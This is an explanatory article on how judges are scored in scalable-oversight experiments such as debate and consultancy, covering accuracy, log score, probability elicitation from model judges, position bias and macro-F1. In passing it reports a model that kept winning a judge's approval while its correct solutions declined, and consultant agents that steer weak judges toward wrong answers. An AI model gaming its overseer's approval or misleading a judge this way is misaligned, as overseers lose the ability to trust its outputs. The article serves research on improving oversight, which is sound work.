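# Scoring the judge in AI oversight experiments: log-probability of the correct answer and accuracy at a 0.5 threshold

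## What an oversight experiment measures, and the two usual scores

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. An oversight experiment tests one method of supervision on a small scale. A judge, either a person or a relatively weak AI model, decides which of two answers to a question is correct. Stronger AI systems, called agents, argue to the judge under a fixed set of rules, called the protocol. The experimenter, who knows the correct answer, then scores the judge, usually by accuracy or log score. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge favoured the correct answer, and the log score is the average logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer. The two scores can rank the same protocols differently.

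### A weak judge and a known answer

Experimenters choose a weak judge on purpose. Li (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, argues that accurate supervision is increasingly urgent because AI systems now match and sometimes surpass human experts on demanding tasks. The supervisor is then the weaker party, and may well be an older model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect developers to use one generation of models to oversee the training of the next. To imitate this gap, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, judge a more capable model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class.

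An oversight protocol can add little if the judge can already answer the questions alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem early, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before, in which the model should know more than the participants but less than the experts who check the result. Their participants answered 57% of a set of specialised exam questions correctly alone and 75% after talking to a chat assistant. On each of the study's two tasks, the results exclude one of the five participants, who did better unaided than the model did (84% on one task, 89% on the other), because the experiment then no longer resembled the situation it was meant to imitate.

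Some experimenters create the gap by hiding information, for instance by letting only the agents read the story that a question is about. Others rely on a difference in ability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5% of a set of abstract puzzles alone, to judge Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%.

The experimenter needs questions with known answers, even though supervision matters most where nobody has an answer key. Without a key, the experimenter cannot tell whether the judge has found the truth or fallen for a good argument. In the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues, a model rewarded only for the judge's approval kept gaining approval while its share of correct solutions fell. They could see this because they had used mathematics problems with reference answers, which they kept out of the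 debate training and used only for measurement. The experimenter also needs the key to set up the test, which requires instructing an agent to defend the wrong answer.

Answer keys contain mistakes. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked debaters who had read the source story to rate the official answer after each debate. The debaters considered about one official answer in ten a toss-up and a few more wrong, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even a very good judge would reach only about 92.5% accuracy.

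### Who speaks to the judge

I use the same example question for all the protocols. It comes from a set of questions that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* about technologies that most people know little about. The question is whether a supersonic aircraft that had an accident in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. The correct answer is the commercial flight.

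In a debate, one agent argues for the commercial flight and another for the test flight, and the judge decides after reading both. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the agent with the true answer has the easier job. The format varies between studies. Carro and colleagues gave each agent three turns of at most 100 words and had both write at the same time, while Michael and colleagues let the judge ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

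Consultancy has one agent, which the experimenter assigns to argue for the commercial flight half the time and the test flight the other half. The judge can usually question the agent but hears nobody contradict it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model may learn to sound right to people who cannot check its claims. Ordinary chatbot use is much like consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

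In open consultancy, the agent chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that this is a stronger baseline than regular consultancy, because an agent trained to be convincing will pick the true answer whenever the truth is easier to argue for. The results need careful reading because today's models usually answer the test questions correctly. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that their agent, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose correctly on 84% of text questions where agent and judge had the same information, so a judge who always agreed with it would also have scored 84%.

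Finally, there is the unaided judge, who sees the question and the two answers and no agent at all. Studies also call this condition "direct QA" or the "naive judge". It is easy to overlook and often the most telling comparison. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, it picked the correct answer 79% of the time after reading a debate, which looks respectable until one learns that it had picked correctly 85% of the time beforehand. (The fall was not statistically significant, but there was certainly no gain.)

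Whether debate appears to help a judge can depend on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better under debate than under consultancy on every type of task. Debate had a clear advantage over the unaided judge only where the agents could read an article that the judge could not see, and even there the weakest judge gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues have since compared a form of debate with open consultancy, which is harder to beat because the agent doesn't have to defend an answer it considers false. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

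### The two scores

Let p be the probability that the judge assigns to the correct answer, which may not be the answer the judge prefers. If the correct answer is that the aircraft was on a commercial flight, a judge who is 70% sure it was on a test flight has p = 0.3, because that leaves 30% for the commercial flight.

For an experiment with N questions, accuracy is the share on which p is above one half:

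accuracy = (number of questions with p > 0.5) / N

The log score is the average of the logarithms:

log score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a judge who is certain of the correct answer every time scores zero, and every other judge scores below zero. The score has no lower limit, because log p falls towards minus infinity as p, the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer, approaches zero. Logarithms here are natural. Michael and colleagues used base 2, which changes the unit (one natural unit is about 1.44 bits) but not the ranking of judges. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) present both scores as the usual ways to grade a judge. The values below follow from the definitions.

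| p | Counts towards accuracy as | log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | -4.605 |
| 0.30 | 0 | -1.204 |
| 0.49 | 0 | -0.713 |
| 0.51 | 1 | -0.673 |
| 0.70 | 1 | -0.357 |
| 0.99 | 1 | -0.010 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 on average | -0.693 |

The accuracy in the last row is for a judge who picks answers by coin toss and is right half the time, while the log score is for a slightly different judge, who reports p = 0.5 on every question. Under the strict definition, the second judge would have an accuracy of zero because 0.5 is not above 0.5, so an experimenter who collects probabilities has to decide in advance how to score ties.

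Now suppose a judge starts at p = 0.51 on the aircraft question, which is almost a guess, and a debate leaves the judge nearly certain of the correct answer, the commercial flight, at p = 0.99. Log p rises by 0.66, but accuracy does not change because p was already above 0.5.

Suppose instead that the judge's probability for the correct answer starts at 0.49 and ends at 0.51. This is a tiny change, but accuracy on this question goes from 0 to 1, the largest change possible, while log p rises by only 0.04.

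Over a whole experiment, the two scores can rank protocols in opposite orders. If one protocol made the small move on every question and a second made the large one, accuracy would rise from 0% to 100% under the first and not at all under the second, yet the second protocol's gain in log score would be more than sixteen times the first's. Real data are less uniform, but judges who don't know the subject do start close to the 0.5 threshold. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and from there a small change in probability is enough to change the verdict.

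Both scores are for experiments in which the judge chooses between two answers, one of them correct. In some recent experiments, an agent instead proposes a single answer and the judge rules on whether it is correct. If most proposals are correct, a judge who approves everything has high accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore reported macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect proposals.

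### Three questions behind one number

People use these scores to answer three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the judge is right, whether it is as confident as it should be, and whether the protocol changed its mind. Accuracy measures only whether the judge is right. The log score also depends on the judge's confidence, so a poor score may come from many wrong verdicts or from a few that the judge was very confident in. A score taken only at the end doesn't show whether the protocol changed the judge's mind, because the judge may have held the same view at the start.

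Michael and colleagues reported separate figures for accuracy, calibration and how far the judge moved toward the correct answer. In their main comparison, people, many of them from a university debate team, took the place of AI agents and argued over stories the judge had not read. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Their stated confidence also matched how often they were right more closely in debate, with an average calibration error of 0.11 against 0.17 in consultancy. They compared the judge's final probability on the correct answer with the initial one, and found a gain of 0.09 bits per round in debate and 0.01 in consultancy.

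That last figure is surprisingly small for judges who were right three times out of four. Their overall scores were also low. Each judge received the base-2 logarithm of p, minus 0.05 for every additional round, and the average in the human consultancies was -1.24. A judge who reported 50% at the outset and stopped there would have received -1. At about four rounds per session, the deduction accounts for at most 0.2, so the logarithm itself averaged roughly the coin-flip value or a little below. With GPT-4 as the agent, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, and the average scores were again worse than -1. The accuracies alone would lead a reader to conclude that all these judges had learned a good deal, while the log scores alone might wrongly suggest that most had learned nothing, even though they picked the correct answer far more often than chance would allow.

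To tell whether the protocol changed the judge's mind, we also need the judge's initial verdict. Carro and colleagues asked people for a verdict before and after the session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Debate finished about 9 percentage points ahead, but the difference between the two changes was about 19 points. Some of that difference may arise because the debate group started lower and had more room to rise. Even so, the final figures alone would not show that the groups started 10 points apart.

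A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if it uses only the average. In another part of the study, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, and Carro and colleagues gave it a true general belief about the topic in half of the runs and a false one in the other half. Overall accuracy changed little after consultancy, from 51.5% to 48%, but it fell from 92% to 75% in the runs with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% in those with a false one. The consultant had changed many verdicts in both directions, and most of the changes cancelled out in the average.

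## Getting a probability out of the judge

Accuracy can be computed from a verdict alone, but the log score needs a probability. Human judges can state one, as they did in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where they could answer anywhere from 5% to 95%. When the judge is a language model, the experimenter can ask for a percentage, read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens "A" and "B" (tokens are the words and word fragments a model writes one at a time), or run the judge many times and count its verdicts.

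These methods can produce quite different values of p for the same judge and debate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or vice versa, and asks evaluators to say which one they tested.

### Asking for a percentage

An experimenter can ask any judge to state a probability, because this requires only the text of the reply. It is best to ask for the probability of a named answer, such as that the aircraft in the earlier example was on a commercial flight. Many prompts instead ask for a verdict and the judge's confidence in it. The experimenter then has to subtract the confidence from 1 whenever the verdict is wrong, so 80% confidence in the test flight becomes p = 0.2.

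Models asked for their confidence tend to give high, round numbers. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly on multiples of five, according to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that a larger model, Google's open Gemma 4 31B, stated 100% confidence on more than 98% of the questions from a hard multiple-choice exam, although none of the four models tested answered even half of them correctly.

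This failure shows up in a histogram of the stated percentages as a few tall bars near 100. A single 100% for the wrong answer makes the log score minus infinity unless the experimenter sets a minimum for p above zero.

A judge's stated probability may also partly reflect its unwillingness to back down, rather than its chance of being right. Kumaran had models answer a question and state their confidence, then later asked them to stand by the answer or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran measured this with AUROC, which for correctness is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). On correctness, stated numbers scored 0.51 to 0.68 and token probabilities 0.62 to 0.80. The models were answering exam questions, not judging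 debates, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

Better prompts improve calibration. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, told models that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue for "True" and then for "False" before deciding whether a text was faithful to its source. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. Across ten models, nearly all of the improvement came from the warning about overconfidence, and arguing both sides hardly affected calibration. The full prompt lowered balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the true and the false cases) by about 1.8 percentage points for older models and raised it by 0.7 for newer ones.

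In an oversight experiment, I would keep the warning if it doesn't make the judge's answers worse, and drop the instruction to argue both sides. That instruction has the unaided judge run a small debate itself, which makes it harder to tell how much outside help affects its judgments.

### Reading the token probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the prompt asks for a single letter, the experimenter can look up the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that point. They rarely sum to one, because the model leaves some probability for other openings such as "The", so the experimenter rescales them. If A is the correct answer:

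p = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

If the judge puts probability 0.60 on "A" and 0.20 on "B", p is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. When most of the probability is on other tokens, the judge was unlikely to answer in the requested format, and the rescaled number means little.

This method needs a model whose weights the experimenter can run, or a provider that returns log-probabilities. Providers return them only for the most likely tokens, so one of the two letters may be missing. Khan and colleagues, who received the top five tokens, gave a missing letter a log-probability of -100. They were ranking candidate arguments, and any very low number would have worked for that. In a log score over 100 questions, one such value would lower the average by a full point, which is more than the difference between the scores of a perfect judge and a coin flip. A missing letter can't be more probable than the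 least likely token returned, so the experimenter knows an upper limit on its probability.

In early work, Khan and colleagues read GPT-4-Turbo's token probabilities on the same transcripts their human judges had seen. Neither the model nor the human judges had read the stories being discussed. The model was consistently overconfident. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first asked GPT-4-Turbo to state its probabilities, which were also overconfident. The model sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

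Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained the judge further (fine-tuned it) on human judgments of 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts. The training examples contained each person's verdict and confidence, and the model learned to write both. Even so, the best-calibrated values were the token probabilities of the debaters' names, and these probabilities no longer clustered near 0 and 1. Such fine-tuning requires many human judgments, and about a tenth of those used here may have been wrong. The fine-tuned judge has also learned to decide as those people did, so its results don't describe the original model.

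Many current models do not return log-probabilities. Hsiao's survey of providers found that Claude has never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI returned them for the top 20 tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for at most five with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and only in some configurations. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 returns them only with reasoning switched off. Access can also end in the middle of a project. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user describes requests that had worked until that day and then returned an error.

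Even when a reasoning model returns token probabilities, they may be useless. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) measured how much probability three reasoning models gave to the most likely point on a rating scale, with thinking on and with it off or at a minimum. This was almost always close to 1.0 in all three models with thinking on, but the probability was more spread out with little or no thinking. This is to be expected, because a model that thinks first has already written out its conclusion before it answers. The token probability then mostly measures whether the answer will match that conclusion, and is weak evidence of whether the conclusion is right.

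The same thing happens when judges write a short analysis first. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check claims and return its analysis and verdict in JSON, a common format in automated evaluation. The probability of the verdict token was above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. In three Qwen3.5 models, it was higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones, even with thinking mode off.

Recalibration can help if the values still vary, but not much if nearly all of them are above 0.999, because they then have almost no variation. Kumaran divided the log-probabilities by a constant, fitted on separate questions with known answers, and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. A constant of 3 turns 0.99 into 0.82. With two answers, this never changes the verdict, because the larger probability stays larger.

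The 2026 evidence is mixed on whether stated percentages or token probabilities are better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two on 490 pairs of answers and found an average calibration error of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Where the token probabilities gave answer A a 3% chance on average, A was the better answer 31% of the time. Hsiao found that stated confidence had overtaken a token-based score on recent GPT models, but the measure was how well agreement with human raters held up on more subjective tasks, not calibration. Kumaran's results favour token probabilities, but in models that chose a letter without reasoning first.

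That difference probably explains much of the disagreement. Token probabilities are a reasonable choice for a judge that immediately answers with a single letter, but asking for a percentage or repeating the whole judgment is safer for a judge that reasons first.

### Counting repeated verdicts

The experimenter can also run the judge several times on the same transcript and take the share of runs that end at the correct answer as p. This needs only the verdicts, though ten runs cost ten times as much as one. For a reasoning judge it deals directly with the problem of the near-certain final token. If r stands for one possible course of reasoning, the judge's overall probability of choosing the correct answer is

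P(correct) = sum over all r of P(r) × P(correct given r)

The final token's probability gives only the last factor, for the one line of reasoning the model happened to produce. If that factor is always close to 0 or 1, the model's uncertainty comes from which reasoning it will produce, and it can be measured only by running the model repeatedly.

The runs have to differ for this to work. A model's temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into each token, and at zero all ten runs may be nearly identical. Qi and colleagues note that this setting is unavailable in some OpenAI models while reasoning is on, so the experimenter has to use the default. When the runs are too similar, the histogram has bars at 0 and 1 and almost nothing in between.

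A judge that makes the same mistake every time, even when its reasoning varies, can also produce a histogram like that, because agreement between runs measures consistency, not correctness. Qi and colleagues tested an existing method that samples five chains of reasoning and uses their agreement as confidence. Its AUROC was 0.65 on checks of news summaries and 0.58 on checks of factual claims, so agreement was only a modest guide to whether the verdict was right. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), agreement among five samples ranged from 0.14 to 0.75, while confidence derived from token probabilities stayed above 0.8, but the agreement scores still had only limited calibration.

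With a small number of runs, the estimate of p can be zero even when the true p isn't. Suppose the judge reads the aircraft debate ten times and wrongly chooses the test flight every time. The share of correct verdicts is zero, which again makes the log score of the whole experiment minus infinity, however well the judge did on the other questions. But a judge with a true p of 0.1 would miss ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

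The usual remedy is smoothing. The simplest version adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong one, so s correct verdicts in n runs give p = (s + 1) / (n + 2).

| Correct verdicts out of 10 | Raw share | Log of raw share | Smoothed p | Log of smoothed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | minus infinity | 0.083 | -2.485 |
| 3 | 0.3 | -1.204 | 0.333 | -1.099 |
| 5 | 0.5 | -0.693 | 0.5 | -0.693 |
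| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.917 | -0.087 |

Smoothing keeps the score finite but makes it depend on choices unrelated to the judge. Adding half a verdict on each side instead of a whole one would change the score in the first row to -3.09. With 100 runs and no correct verdict, adding a whole verdict on each side gives -4.62. Even a judge that is right in every run can't reach a score of zero. Scores for two protocols are therefore comparable only if the experimenter used the same number of runs and the same smoothing for both.

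It also matters whether the experimenter uses the runs to estimate p or to take a vote. Khan and colleagues found that the majority verdict of several GPT-4-Turbo runs was about 4 percentage points more accurate than a single run in debate, and up to half a point less accurate in consultancy. A majority vote is in effect a different judge, so a study that uses one for debate should also use one for the baselines.

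### Swapping the order of the answers

Whatever the method, p may depend on which answer comes first. Khan and colleagues gave model judges the same arguments with the answers in positions A and B swapped, and some verdicts changed. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias. The researchers expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident whenever the order decided its verdict. Its confidence was lower on average in those cases, but they reported that in 25% of cases it reversed its verdict and was still more than 98% confident. The base model, the version before training as a chat assistant, which they thought would give better-calibrated probabilities, had such a strong position bias that it always chose A.

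The standard precaution is to judge every transcript in both orders and average the results, as Khan and colleagues recommend. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) does the same when comparing two texts. A judge that gives 0.9 to whichever answer is in position A will have p = 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. The average is 0.5, the right value for a judge that has learned nothing from the debate.

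The experimenter still has to decide whether to average the probabilities or their logarithms. Say the judge gives the commercial flight a probability of 0.9 when it is answer A and 0.3 when it is answer B. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.6, and log 0.6 is -0.51. Taking the logarithms first gives -0.105 and -1.204, whose average is -0.65. Averaging the probabilities first always gives a score at least as high, and the two scores are equal only when the judge gives the same probability in both orders.

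Both calculations are valid. The first scores a judge that always reads both orders and reports the average, while the second gives the expected score of a judge that reads only one order, chosen at random. The choice also affects accuracy, since the average of 0.6 counts as one correct verdict, whereas the separate readings count as one right and one wrong. If the protocol would use both orders in practice, the experimenter should average the probabilities first. Both values are worth keeping in either case, because a gap as large as 0.6 between them suggests that the judge is sensitive to order, and the average hides this.

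### Numbers that are easy to mistake for p

Several recent studies of debate report log-probabilities that don't measure the judge's belief. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) recorded the log-probability of each token in the debaters' reasoning and compared these values with another model's ratings of the argument's quality. They left out the agent that reads the exchange and gives the final answer, which is the closest to a judge. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) is also about confidence in the tokens of an argument.

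The average log-probability of the tokens in a debater's argument measures how predictable the wording was to the model that wrote it. It can look just like a log score, and an average of -0.2 converts to a probability of 0.82, but that number doesn't measure belief in the answer. A fluent argument for the wrong answer may score very well. Likewise, in a judge's own reasoning, only the tokens that give the verdict bear directly on p.

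A debater's stated chance of winning is not p either. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, asked debaters for this number after each speech. The average rose from 73% to 83% over three rounds, even though the two sides' chances can't sum to more than 100%.

### Settings to report

To make p reproducible, a report on an oversight experiment should state:

- the judge's exact model version, the dates of the runs, and whether reasoning was on and at what effort
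- the method used to obtain p, with the full prompt and output format, including whether the judge gave the probability of a named answer or its confidence in its own verdict
- for token probabilities, the tokens counted as each answer, how many tokens the provider returned, the treatment of missing ones, and how much probability fell outside the two answers
- for repeated runs, their number, the temperature and the smoothing formula
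- whether the judge saw both orders, and whether the averaging came before or after the logarithm
- any fine-tuning or recalibration, and the questions used for it, which should not be among the test questions
- the number of refusals and unreadable replies, and how they entered the score
- any difference between these settings for the protocols and for the unaided judge

A histogram of p for each protocol takes little space and lets readers check for most of the failures above.

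## Scoring by accuracy: counting verdicts on the right side of 0.5

Scoring by accuracy requires only a verdict, so experimenters can skip most of the work of eliciting a probability. This helps when the judge is a model whose provider returns no token probabilities, or a person who can't say whether they are 70% or 80% sure.

Accuracy also lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much a single question can change it. With 128 questions, a wrong verdict lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points however confident the judge was, whereas one answer with p = 0 makes the log score minus infinity. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide to scoring predictions, lists ease of communication as another advantage. Most readers immediately understand "right 84% of the time", unlike an average log probability of -0.45.

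Accuracy suits yes-or-no decisions. If a developer merges a piece of code whenever the judge approves it, the result is the same whether the judge's probability was 51% or 99%. But a threshold of 0.5 is appropriate only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

### Proper but not strictly proper

A scoring rule is proper if a judge cannot improve its expected score by reporting something other than its real belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper.

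Suppose a judge believes there is a 70% chance that the supersonic aircraft was on a commercial flight. Any report above 0.5 for the commercial flight counts as a verdict for it, and the judge expects that verdict to be right 70% of the time. Any report below 0.5 counts as a verdict for the test flight, which the judge expects to be right 30% of the time. If b is the judge's belief in an answer and r is the probability it reports for that answer, then:

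expected accuracy = b if r > 0.5, and 1 - b if r < 0.5

A judge that gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct gets the best expected accuracy whether it reports 0.7, 0.51 or 0.99. It therefore has a reason to be honest about which answer it favours, but not about how confident it is. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes this kind of score as unable to distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold.

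Some critics go further and call accuracy improper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, reject that claim, which they had found on blogs, but agree that accuracy has serious limitations as a measure of performance. They also analyse a score that is improper, the average of p itself, which an experimenter might easily choose as a compromise. Unlike accuracy, this score rewards exaggeration. The judge in the example would expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from an honest report, but 0.70 from claiming to be certain.

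Accuracy needs a rule for ties, where p is exactly 0.5. If p has to be above 0.5 to count, a judge with no idea which answer is correct expects a score of zero from honestly reporting 0.5 and one half from reporting 0.51, so accuracy isn't proper at that point. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) lists three conventions for ties: credit both answers, credit one of them by a fixed order, or credit neither. Crediting both is the worst, because a judge who reports 0.5 on every question would then score 100%. Crediting one by a fixed order keeps accuracy proper, and so does giving half a point for each tie. Half a point has the advantage of not depending on where the correct answer was listed. Ties occur in practice, for instance when a judge goes only by position and the experimenter averages its reports over both answer orders.

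Accuracy ignores a judge's confidence, which can be informative. Carro and colleagues pooled the human judges who had read a debate on the question they were deciding, and found that 61.3% of their verdicts were correct. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were correct. A supervisor could use that difference to decide which verdicts to check again, but couldn't learn of it from the overall accuracy alone.

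### What a single figure conceals

Even if only the verdicts matter, one overall percentage may not show which kinds of questions the judge gets right. An early example is a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which tested four judges of different strengths on nine tasks with 128 questions each. The tasks ranged from reading comprehension to mathematics, logic and questions about images. In the comparisons described here, the agent was Gemini Pro 1.5.

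The researchers also compared open consultancy with open debate. In open debate, one debater defends the answer the model would have chosen itself, and the other must defend the alternative. For this comparison, the researchers reused the sessions in which they had assigned the answers, keeping only those where the assigned answer matched the model's own choice.

The agent chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article hidden from the judge, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. In open consultancy, judges had high accuracy when the consultant was right and low accuracy when it was wrong, because they tended to agree with it either way. Open debate narrowed this gap, as judges did much better when the agent had chosen the wrong answer and somewhat worse when it had chosen the right one.

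Overall accuracy, however, was higher under open consultancy than under debate on the questions with a hidden article. On the others, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, and the weaker judges did worse under debate. Anyone who read only these figures would probably choose consultancy, although its judges were much worse at noticing the agent's mistakes.

This happens because overall accuracy is a weighted average. If s is the share of questions on which the agent argues for the correct answer:

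accuracy = s × (accuracy when the agent is right) + (1 - s) × (accuracy when the agent is wrong)

An agent's mistakes count less the more capable it is. The figures below are invented except for the two values of s, which are the study's values for text questions without a hidden article and for questions with images.

| Protocol | Agent right | Agent wrong | Overall, s = 0.84 | Overall, s = 0.71 |
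|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 95% | 15% | 82.2% | 71.8% |
| Open debate | 87% | 50% | 81.1% | 76.3% |

The judges behave identically in the last two columns, yet consultancy wins in one and debate in the other.

An experimenter should therefore report accuracy separately for questions on which the agent argued for the correct answer and those on which it argued for the wrong one, with the number of questions in each group. In an open debate, questions are grouped by the answer the model chose for itself. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the questions their agent got wrong were harder than average, which would lower the judge's accuracy on them under any protocol. The questions the agent gets wrong are also the smaller group, although they matter most. If the agent is right on 84% of a task's 128 questions, it is wrong on only about 20.

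The same advice applies to anything else that divides the judges into groups. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true or a false general belief before a debate, its overall accuracy changed little, from 52.3% before the debate to 50.8% after. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, so the debate strengthened whatever the judge already believed. Consultancy, as described earlier, had the opposite effect in both groups.

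### When most proposals are correct

The problem is worse when the judge only approves or rejects a single proposal, because a judge that approves everything will have high accuracy if most proposals are correct. Questions with two answers mostly avoid this if the experimenter randomises which answer comes first.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rejected accuracy for this reason in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, warning that it can hide the direction of a judge's mistakes. In their form of debate, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic (the same model in a second role) decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. The judge then rules on the solution. In open consultancy, the judge hears only the proposer's defence. The proposers solved between 60% and 74% of the 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. Hearing only a defence tends to make a judge more willing to approve,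 and when most proposals are correct, that alone can raise accuracy.

They used macro-F1 instead, which starts with a separate score for each of the two verdicts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "correct", a hit is a correct proposal that the judge approves, a false alarm is a wrong proposal that it approves, and a miss is a correct proposal that it rejects. For the verdict "incorrect", a hit is a wrong proposal that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct proposal that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong proposal that it approves. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts.

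The table applies this to Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro on the puzzles, using counts calculated from the published percentages. The proposer was right on 75 of the 120 puzzles and wrong on 45. The first row shows a hypothetical judge that approves every answer.

| Judge | Correct proposals approved | Wrong proposals rejected | Accuracy | F1, "correct" | F1, "incorrect" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
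| Approves everything | 75 of 75 | 0 of 45 | 62.5% | 0.769 | 0 | 0.385 |
| After consultancy | 74 of 75 | 23 of 45 | 80.8% | 0.865 | 0.667 | 0.766 |
| After debate | 75 of 75 | 35 of 45 | 91.7% | 0.938 | 0.875 | 0.906 |

The imaginary judge's accuracy of 62.5% seems passable, but its macro-F1 is only 0.385. Debate beats consultancy by 10.8 points in accuracy and 14.0 in macro-F1, and nearly all of this advantage comes from rejecting wrong solutions.

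Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. The last two columns give the number of wrong proposals the judge approved, as a percentage of all questions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Wrong and approved, consultancy | Wrong and approved, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% | 8.3% |
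| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | -0.2 points | 13.3% | 14.9% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, approvals of wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all questions. The proposer was right on most questions, so the drop is larger as a share of wrong proposals alone. Gemini 3 Flash approved 49% of wrong proposals after consultancy and 22% after debate. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 70% and 47%. These errors matter most if the verdicts serve as training rewards, because each one rewards a model for a wrong answer.

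The other two pairs showed no significant change. These sample sizes rule out a gain of more than roughly 3 to 5 points, but not a smaller one. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic was better than the unassisted judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judge also had to check what the critic said. Claude Opus reviewed transcripts and found that gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

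The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt for Qwen3.5-35B cut debate's advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mostly because the judge did better in consultancy. With the simpler prompt and the larger Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the advantage shrank to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Debate's macro-F1 hardly changed in any of these variations, so the original prompt had increased debate's advantage mainly by lowering the judge's score in consultancy.

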